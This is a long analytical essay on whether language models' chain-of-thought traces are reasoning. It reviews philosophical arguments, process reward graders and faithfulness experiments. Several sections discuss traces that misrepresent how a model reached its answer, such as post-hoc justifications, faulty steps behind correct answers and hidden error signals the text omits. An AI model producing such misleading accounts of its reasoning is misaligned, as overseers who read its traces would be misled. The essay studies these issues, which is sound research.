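In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that a good enough imitation of reasoning is a form of reasoning. They describe reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and think this can be purely a matter of behaviour. A model imitates a person thinking out loud, then learns from what it has written, corrects itself and reaches results it didn't have before.

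Kempt and Lavie don't claim that models understand what they write. They point out that children learn to reason partly by imitating others, and that adults often use rules of thumb without grasping the principles behind them. They also think the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021, no longer fits reasoning models, because a parrot gains no information from its own utterances.

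The argument is strongest for activities in which a successful imitation produces the same result as the original. Unlike a simulated storm, which doesn't make anyone wet, a simulated addition produces a real sum. If reasoning is like addition in this respect, a model that learned it by copying people is still reasoning.

An obvious objection is that two models could write the same trace in different ways. One might work out the answer as it writes, while the other recalls the answer from its training data and writes plausible steps to go with it. A definition based on the text would count both as reasoning. Kempt and Lavie could reply that the two models would behave differently in other situations, such as when someone changes a number in the trace. This is a good reply, but it means we can't identify simulated reasoning just by reading a trace.

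Reasoning in Harman's sense also requires the model to have beliefs or plans it can revise. Kempt and Lavie say that models don't "know" things in the demanding sense of having mental states. If models have no beliefs or plans of any kind, then producing a trace isn't reasoning in this sense, however well the model performs.

Two results fit Kempt and Lavie's account badly. The first, which they discuss, is the success of filler tokens, since a row of dots doesn't imitate anyone thinking out loud. They treat this as a sign of non-human computation, which seems right, but then imitation can't explain the success of filler tokens. They also say that one wrong step in the simulated process will carry through to the output, but in the experiment with three-digit sums, GPT-OSS-20B usually reached the right total despite a planted error.

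### Reasoning as a human would

Kempt and Lavie think models reason in a fundamentally different way from people, but Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the unit distance proof had relied on anything outside the model's chain of thought, such as Lean, Bubeck replied that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that humans don't use Lean when they reason.

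OpenAI's summary of the trace supports the comparison to some extent, since mathematicians also try simple constructions and check their estimates against known limits. But some of the resemblance could come from the experts' rewriting of the trace.

Even if Bubeck is right, the trace may not show all of the model's reasoning. Harman believes that most human thought is not in language, and that even thought in language may be only partly so. If Harman is right, a model that reasoned like a human would do much of its reasoning outside the words. Bubeck told Quanta that OpenAI had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it, but if the comparison with humans holds, readers will see only part of the reasoning there.

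The comparison is also hard to test. People rationalise, make slips, mutter to themselves and skip steps when they reason, so a model could do any of these things and still be reasoning like a human. The maze experiments are harder to reconcile with the comparison, because we would not expect a person who studied solutions to the wrong problems to do as well as someone who studied the right ones. But the main maze models were tiny compared with the model that solved the unit distance problem. Bubeck dismisses some other critical results, from Apple, as the product of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and could say that the maze results are equally irrelevant to current models.

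Goedecke's *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* also defends models by comparing them with people. The post responds to a paper in which Arizona State University researchers trained a model with about 600,000 parameters to transform strings of letters, for instance by moving each letter one place along the alphabet. The model struggled with combinations of operations it hadn't seen in training, and the researchers concluded that its reasoning was a mirage. Goedecke replies that people also rely on familiar templates and often reason badly outside their own field, so the paper compares models with an ideal reasoner who doesn't exist.

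Goedecke also argues that shifting letters is computation, not reasoning, because it never requires a model to notice that it has taken a wrong turn. Reasoning involves choosing between paths, so Goedecke calls "Wait" the most important token in a reasoning model, although a model can write "Wait" without changing course. By this standard, dropping 27 from the list of primes is reasoning, while multiplying 23 by 17 is only computation. This view is close to Harman's idea that reasoning can remove beliefs as well as add them, but Goedecke thinks that reasoning probably requires language, and Harman doesn't.

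### The case against the word "reasoning"

Kambhampati and colleagues recommend that researchers stop calling intermediate tokens, their term for the raw trace, "reasoning" or "thinking". But they accept that the tokens improve performance, and they don't object to research on why. They also accept that some passages may make sense to a human reader, but deny that readers can count on this. Models learn from text in which people explain their thinking, so they write similar text whether or not anything in the network corresponds to it.

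DeepSeek-R1 appears to have a sudden insight when it writes "aha". A person who says this may be expressing a change that has just happened in their mind. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such internal state, and that its next forward pass differs from the last only in having one more token of input.

The second part is true, but it doesn't support the conclusion. A pass with "27 = 3 × 9" in its context also has only a few more tokens than one without it, and those tokens can change the answer. Models' hidden states can shift sharply, even if words like "aha" are an unreliable sign of such shifts.

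Kambhampati also told Quanta that, given how developers train language models, it would be harder for a model to describe its reasoning step by step than to guess the solution. So it makes little sense, he argued, to think that the model gives such a description first. This is a good objection to reading a trace as a report. But a model can write a useful intermediate result without describing its own workings. To multiply 23 by 17, for example, it can write "23 × 10 = 230", which is easier than guessing 391 and makes the rest of the problem easier.

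Kambhampati's own hypothesis is that models do "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. In his view, the trace adds text to the model's input that makes a useful continuation more likely, as people sometimes mumble to themselves to jog their memory. The choice of words barely matters, although related words may help.

*Position* adds evidence from question answering, where models fine-tuned on correct answers with incorrect traces did better than models fine-tuned on correct answers with correct traces. In a related study, training another model on R1's long, meandering traces worked better than training it on clearer ones, although people rated R1's traces lowest for interpretability. So the traces that help a model most may be hard for a person to follow.

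These results show that developers can't assume useful traces are correct or clear, but they don't show that content rarely matters after ordinary training. The retrieval hypothesis doesn't easily account for parity questions, where a text that was merely on the right topic wouldn't give the model an accurate count, or for the altered sums, where the specific number in the trace mattered.

Kambhampati and colleagues make an exception for tool calls, such as a request to a weather service. They describe a tool call as a commitment because it has to mean something to the program that receives it and may have effects that the model can't undo. The exception is reasonable, but it shows that a model can write text with a definite use in the middle of a trace. Generating text one token at a time therefore isn't enough to show that the rest of the trace lacks meaning.

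Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, are also sceptical. They look at abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation, such as from a wet lawn to overnight rain. They argue that models produce text that looks like abduction because they have learned from people who reason this way, and that the underlying process only samples likely words.

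Floridi and colleagues use the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with hypotheses, and the context of justification, in which they test them. They think models seem to only come up with hypotheses, since models don't check their suggestions against reality. Their view is nearly the opposite of the worry that traces are justifications for answers the model already has.

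Their point is convincing about the wet lawn, because a model without sensors or tools can't look outside. It is less convincing about arithmetic, where a model can test whether 27 is prime by dividing it by 3 in the trace. Saying that the process is random doesn't help either. Floridi and colleagues give the example of Jones, who wears a suit only when a morning coin toss comes up heads. His clothes look random to anyone who doesn't know about the coin, but they follow a strict rule. Similarly, a model's choice of words may be partly random even though the network calculates the probabilities by a definite procedure.

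### Reasoning in the hidden states

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) proposes that researchers should look for a model's reasoning mainly in its hidden states. On this view, the trace is a partial interface that sometimes reflects what the hidden states contain and sometimes influences them, but it isn't the reasoning itself.

Wang compares this with two alternatives. In one, the model's reasoning depends mostly on the meaning of the written steps, and in the other it depends mostly on the extra computation, whatever form that takes. Ordinary experiments can't separate the three, because asking a model to think step by step changes the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation at once.

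A better experiment needs a control for each. Researchers can change the relevant content of the trace and compare this with a trace of similar length that lacks the content. They can change the relevant hidden states and compare this with a sham change. And they can give the model more computation without changing either. Wang selected the best method of each kind and compared them at equal computational cost:

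| Task | Best method | Lead over the next best, in points |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | Working on hidden states | 1.9 |
| Questions that combine facts from several texts | Working on written steps | 2.3 |
| Harder maths problems that require a lot of search | Extra computation | 3.4 |
| Writing code | No clear winner | 0.6 |

For the questions in the second row, Wang made success depend on the model's written plan for finding information, so the written steps were bound to matter.

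Wang also compared the text with the hidden states. On the school maths problems, corrupting the text while keeping the relevant hidden states did 4.9 points less damage than removing those hidden states while keeping the text. On the questions with a written plan, it did 1.9 points more damage. The evidence is therefore more mixed than the paper's title suggests, and Wang presents the latent view only as a default that may be wrong for particular tasks.

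Treating text and hidden states as competitors is also problematic. The network computes everything from hidden states, so a written number can affect a later token only by affecting them. It is unsurprising, then, that interfering with the right hidden states often has a larger effect than interfering with the words. Someone could show in the same way that a person doing long multiplication does the work in their brain and not on the paper, but the person might still be unable to do it without the paper.

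Wang criticises the extra-computation view because its supporters could explain any improvement afterwards by saying that more computation helped. The latent view would have a similar problem if it counted every effect of the text as an effect on hidden states, because no experiment could then show that the text itself mattered. Wang avoids this by saying in advance that the evidence would favour the written steps if changing their meaning had an effect that a meaning-preserving change of similar length did not.

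Parity questions are a problem for the view that the trace is only an interface, because the process depended on the written count even though the hidden states did the counting.

Showing that nearly all of a model's computation happens in its hidden states doesn't settle whether that computation is reasoning. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that vision involves inference in the early visual system, although nobody thinks that people infer anything when they see. Harman likewise found it hard to separate unconscious reasoning from other unconscious computation.

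### How a product can return to the process

If we apply Harman's doubts about conscious reasoning to a trace, then "23 × 7 = 161" is the result of an activity that took place in the network, during the forward passes that led to "161". On this view, the trace is a series of results, even if the model needs every one of them to reach the answer.

Harman's discussion of practical reasoning also suggests this. When someone thinks about where to go and then walks there, Harman counts the change in the person's intentions as part of the reasoning, and the walking as only its intended result. Writing a token could likewise be only a result of reasoning that happens inside the network.

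But walking somewhere usually ends the deliberation, whereas a model reads what it has written and continues. Harman's view that arguments, calculations and proofs can help people reason explains how this could work. A written proof is still not the reasoning, but people can use it to reason further. Similarly, "161" is the product of one stage of a calculation and the starting point of the next.

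A written line can help in this way for different reasons. The 161 helps because the model needs the number later and no longer has to work it out. The sentence "a number below 49 is prime if 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it" helps because of what it implies about 37, 41 and any other number the model might consider. Only the second kind of help closely resembles what Harman has in mind. A model might use its trace mainly to store results and only occasionally as an argument.

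Harman also counts discussing and negotiating with others as reasoning. He calls this external reasoning and distinguishes it from internal reasoning, which people do by themselves. When two people argue about whether 27 is prime, what they say is part of their external reasoning because it is part of what they do together. In his outline, Harman mentions a theory that conscious individual reasoning is modelled on group discussion, which he associates with Allan Gibbard and with Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber.

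A trace resembles such a discussion in some ways. It can contain a claim, an objection and then a concession, all in words that later passes of the model can use. If a trace is like external reasoning, writing it can be part of the reasoning and not just its result. The analogy is imperfect because each person in a discussion has a view that the others can't see, while every pass of a model runs the same network on the same text.

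### Does later thought have to go through the page?

A more important difference is that a person remembers more between steps than they write down. Someone who writes "230" on a notepad also remembers why they wrote it and what they planned to do next, so they could lose the notepad and carry on. A model carries only its tokens from one pass to the next. Levy and colleagues therefore object to calling a trace a "scratchpad", because a person's scratchpad supplements their memory.

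A trace is a better candidate than a person's notes for being part of the reasoning process, because every token in it becomes part of the input to the model's next pass. A diary, by contrast, can describe someone's thinking without ever affecting it.

The network may still give a token almost no weight, and the experiments with deleted and altered steps suggest that this often happens. It may also use a token in a way that doesn't match the token's ordinary meaning. For example, the program that adds 10 to the Catalan numbers depends completely on what it has written, but a reader would misunderstand all of it.

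A written word can also leave out uncertainty that the model can still use. Suppose that after "so the number of primes is" the network gives "five" a probability of 0.6 and "four" a probability of 0.4, and the software picks "five". A reader sees only "five", but when the network computes later words, it can also use the hidden states that led to those probabilities. If the model then writes "or is it four?", the question may come from uncertainty that was present before "five" was picked.

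People sometimes depend on what they write nearly as much as a model does. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers without writing down the intermediate results, and a person who copies one wrongly will usually get the wrong answer, because their later steps depend on what they wrote. Unlike a model, though, a person can usually remember something of how they reached the answer and report it afterwards.

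A model that writes "I first thought it was five" may only be reading the word "five" earlier in the text. To report how the network arrived at "five", it would need information about that computation as well as its result. Levy and colleagues draw a related distinction between a state and a log. A log records what happened, while a state only has to contain what the next step needs. Many different computations can lead to the same state, so a trace could be essential to finding an answer and still be a poor record of how the model found it.

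## By what standard should a trace be judged?

People who call a trace good may mean that it is a good argument, good reasoning or an accurate report. An argument is good if its premises are true and support the conclusion. Reasoning is good if each revision was sensible given the information available at that point. This includes dropping the right claims and stopping at the right time. A report is good if it is faithful, meaning it correctly represents what led the model to its answer.

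The trace about the primes between 20 and 40 is a bad argument because it makes false claims and skips steps. It is better as reasoning. Listing 27 was careless, but the model was right to drop it and lower the count after factoring it. Whether the trace is a faithful report depends on what happened in the network.

### Where the standards disagree

Suppose a model has memorised that 23 × 17 = 391 but still writes out 230 + 161 = 391, without using the sum. The argument is correct and anyone can check it, but it is a misleading account of how the model got its answer. There is also hardly any reasoning to judge, because the steps didn't change or test anything.

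A false step makes a proof defective even if the next line withdraws it, but good reasoning can include false steps. OpenAI's summary of the unit distance trace, for example, includes a guess about groups of points that a counterexample then refutes. Someone who never risked a wrong guess would find few proofs, so whether a guess was right matters less than whether it was worth trying and whether the reasoner gave it up when the evidence contradicted it.

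Good reasoning can also lead to a false conclusion. If a normally reliable calculator returns 151 for 23 × 7, a model that goes on to write 230 + 151 = 381 has drawn a sensible conclusion from a false premise. But a model might also reach a correct result through poor reasoning, such as by dropping 37 from its list of primes and later putting it back, both times for no reason. The final list would be correct, but the revisions would fail Harman's standard that people should change their beliefs only for a positive reason.

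A faithful trace can describe a bad inference. A model might answer a question about primes by treating every odd number that doesn't end in 5 as prime, and state this rule in its trace. The trace would be bad as an argument and as reasoning, but it would show what went wrong, and a reader could predict that the model would call 49 prime. The instructions for judges in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) allow a trace with errors to count as faithful and a trace whose steps are all correct to count as unfaithful.

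A correct answer isn't a reliable sign that a trace is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares the steps an answer should depend on with the steps it actually depends on, and finds no consistent link between overall faithfulness and correctness across models and datasets. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, wrong answers depended more than correct ones on steps that shouldn't have mattered.

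### The origins of step grading

Developers who reward only the final answer enforce none of these standards on the trace, because every step in it gets the same credit. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines 1,000 solutions by a small Qwen model. In solutions with correct answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in those with wrong answers, 49.9% were correct.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of the two approaches on a task in ordinary language in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained one model to imitate human solutions step by step, and another on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The models gave wrong answers about equally often (22.3% and 23.5%). But among solutions with correct answers, human raters found mistakes in 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the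 second's. The raters often disagreed, so these rates of mistakes are rough.

The raters had to mark the first major mistake, which could be a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. By this rule, listing 27 is a mistake even if the model removes it a moment later.

At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to harder maths problems. People stopped labelling a solution at its first bad step. The researchers then trained a model to grade steps, and scored each solution by the probability that every step was correct:

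$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{step } t \text{ is correct})$$

A grader can score a solution by multiplying together the probabilities that each step is correct. If a solution has five steps and each gets 0.95, the score is about 0.77. If one of the five gets 0.05 instead, the score falls to about 0.04, and no later correction can raise it, which is also how we judge proofs. On recent science and maths exam questions, picking the highest-scoring of 100 solutions this way gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers.

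The labelling instructions also included part of the standard for reasoning. A step had to be reasonable as well as correct, and the top label required progress towards the solution, even though a true but pointless step doesn't invalidate a proof.

Lightman and colleagues argue that step grading is safer than answer grading because it directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse. It does reward text that people endorse, but their grader reads only that text, so it can't check whether the model reached its answer in the way the text describes.

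### What step graders reward now

Stopping at the first error makes more sense for short, tidy solutions than for the traces of reasoning models, which often make mistakes and recover from them. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested three step-level graders on solutions with correct answers, some without errors and others with errors that the model later corrected. The best grader accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones. Another accepted 79% and 27%. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) likewise reports that graders trained on tidy final responses struggle with the traces that come before those responses.

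Yang and colleagues therefore counted a step as wrong if it built on an error, and as right if it corrected the error or started a sound new approach. In the primes example, "27" and "so five" would be wrong, and "27 = 3 × 9, drop it" would be right. They also scored each solution by its last step instead of multiplying all the step scores, so a corrected error no longer lowered the solution's score.

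The steps between an error and its correction are still hard to grade. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that after a mistake, a model can follow a correct method and get wrong numbers, or follow a wrong method and get the right ones. The line 230 + 151 = 381 is an example of the first case. The new rules count it as wrong because it builds on a false number, but the reasoning is fine unless the model had reason to doubt the 151.

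In another common method, researchers have a model continue from a step several times, typically eight, and score the step by how often the model reaches the correct answer. If seven of eight continuations from "so five" correct the error involving 27 and end in "four", the step scores 7/8, although it is false. Like the $\Phi_t$ discussed earlier, this score estimates the chance of success, and it is a poor guide to whether the step itself is correct or sensible.

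Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared graders trained on such forecasts with graders trained on labels from people or from another model:

| Source of the training labels | Finding the first error (F1 score) | Accuracy when choosing among 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another model's judgments | 46.5 | 65.3% |
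| People's judgments | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The F1 score combines how well a grader locates errors with how well it recognises error-free solutions. The graders' order is exactly reversed in the last column, although the differences there are small. A grader that is good at picking correct answers may therefore be bad at finding faulty steps. Zhang and colleagues also found that four publicly available graders gave their lowest score to the final step in over 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these graders were largely grading answers.

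Grading instructions from 2026 still differ on whether to count an error that the trace later corrects. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) instructs a model to label a step incorrect if later text corrects a flaw in it, even when the trace reaches the right answer, which is the standard for a proof. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to judging traces as reasoning. Its grading instructions count a mistake as an error only if the model doesn't explicitly correct it, and they include a label, "reversion", for steps in which a model needlessly doubts or withdraws something that was right.

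They use the same labels in training. A wrong final answer earns nothing, while a trace with a correct answer earns

$$Q = S_u \cdot \kappa \cdot \prod_k (1 - \lambda_k r_k)$$

Here $S_u$ is the share of useful steps, and $\kappa$ shrinks slowly as the number of steps grows. Each $r_k$ is the share of steps with one of the four bad labels, and $\lambda_k$ is the penalty for that label: 0.40 for errors, 0.25 for reversions, 0.20 for redundant steps and 0.05 for mechanical ones such as routine arithmetic.

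The penalty for reversions resembles Harman's conservatism, but it relies on hindsight. A grader who knows the correct solution will count any doubt about a correct step as a reversion. But the standard for reasoning depends on the information available at the time, and the model writes the trace without the solution. Checking a doubtful step can therefore be sensible even if the step turns out to be right.

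This stage of training changed the style of the traces more than the results. The share of useful steps rose from 60.7% to 64.5% and the traces became 16% shorter, but accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 66.4%. An earlier stage, which rewarded correct answers to a series of smaller questions, had produced a much larger gain.

Another approach is to apply the standard for arguments only to the finished argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade proofs, with 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Because a grader could give the right score while inventing errors, they trained another model to check whether the errors it listed were real. The model that wrote the proofs was also rewarded for assessing its own work accurately. That model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam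 competition, where the best human score was 90. The grader saw only the problem and the submitted proof, so the model was not penalized for false starts before the submission.

### Right answers with faulty justifications

If a trace is a justification, its quality may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* by having five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters give an answer first and the steps afterwards. They then looked for changes to the question that would spoil the steps but leave the answer intact. One method inserted stray words and symbols, and the other slightly altered the numbers that represent the question inside the network.

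In one case, a model had to divide 48 doughnuts equally among 4 boxes. After the researchers inserted the stray text, it still answered 12, but wrote that 4 × 4 = 16 doughnuts and that 16 / 4 = 12. The second equation is false and seems to be there only to reach the answer. The inserted text had split the "48" in the question into "4" and "8", which may explain where the model got its extra 4.

After the disturbance, models gave a correct answer with faulty steps on an average of 3.7% to 15.2% of the questions they had originally answered correctly, depending on the model and method. In every model, the disturbance more often made the answer itself wrong. With one model on multi-step maths problems, inserting random text produced the mismatch 10.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the full method. Another language model judged the steps, and it agreed with people only about 80% of the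 time. Because the mismatch rates are so low, misjudgments could account for many of the reported cases.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that correct answers often hide fragile justifications. Their experiment shows that this can happen, but the models always gave the answer first, so it can't show how often steps written *before* an answer are mere justifications. Answering first also made multi-step problems very hard. The models got only 10% to 25% of them right, so the experiment left out most of the problems for which a model needs its steps.

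### Signs of failure that the text doesn't show

The start of a trace can read well even when the process behind it is likely to fail. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer to a maths problem would be wrong. Using only the first step of the trace, the probe reached an AUC of 0.787 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, while a classifier that read the words of that step reached 0.590. When asked, the model rated its confidence in wrong traces at an average of 4.55 out of 5, nearly as high as the 4.87 for correct ones.

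The first-step result comes from 89 traces, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.634 to 0.840. The text classifier was simple and based on word frequencies, so a capable reader might notice more. Problem difficulty could also explain part of the signal, since a model is more likely to fail on hard problems whatever it writes. To check this, the researchers compared correct and wrong traces for the same problem. The probe still gave wrong traces higher error scores in four models, though the difference was small in one. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 showed no such difference, but it had only 14 suitable problems.

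Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the answers. Steering the model away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Choosing the trace with the lowest error score from 12 attempts gave 62% accuracy, while taking the most common answer gave 75%. Asking the model to revise traces the probe had flagged didn't help. Copying hidden states from correct traces into new attempts usually made things worse, and at one setting reduced accuracy to zero.

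They call the signal diagnostic, not causal, and compare it to a thermometer, which can detect a fever but can't cure it. The failed interventions support this but don't rule out a causal role. When copied hidden states make the output incoherent, the experiment may have broken the model. In another of their tests, subtracting the error direction raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47% on a small set of problems.

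The researchers also say that the model conceals what it knows about its errors. This claim fits poorly with their main conclusion. A faithful trace has to represent what led to the answer, so leaving out the signal doesn't make the trace unfaithful if the signal played no part in producing the answer. The probe's success does show that a sensible first step is weak evidence that the rest of the process will go well.

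### What a good trace tells a reader

A proof that a reader can check supports its conclusion however it was produced. The written steps for 23 × 17 establish the product even if the model had memorised it or produced the steps at random. In Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a related point about AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures. She says scientists can use its results even though nobody knows exactly how it gets them.

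Where an argument came from matters more when the argument is inconclusive. For example, Claude's estimate of the number of giraffe spots deserves less trust once a reader knows which side of the threshold the model preferred, because the estimate may omit considerations on the other side. Similarly, a plausible argument is weak evidence if the model could have argued just as plausibly for the opposite answer.

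A good argument is also weak evidence of what the model will do next. A model that calculated 391 from the steps it wrote can probably also multiply 47 by 83, but we have much less reason to expect this if it remembered the answer. To tell the two apart, we need evidence about the process, such as the effect of changing a number in the trace, or results on many other multiplications. Mitchell wants models to be right for the right reason so that people can trust them even where answers are hard to verify.

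Researchers can test whether an explanation helps predict a model's behaviour by showing it to a second model, which then predicts what the first will do when the input changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations improved these predictions for every model tested, on data such as the records of heart patients. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studies mistakes and odd behaviour in response to open-ended prompts, and reports no improvement from the explanations of two Qwen models. After the researchers trained these models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weaker predictors, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, which made stronger predictors less accurate.
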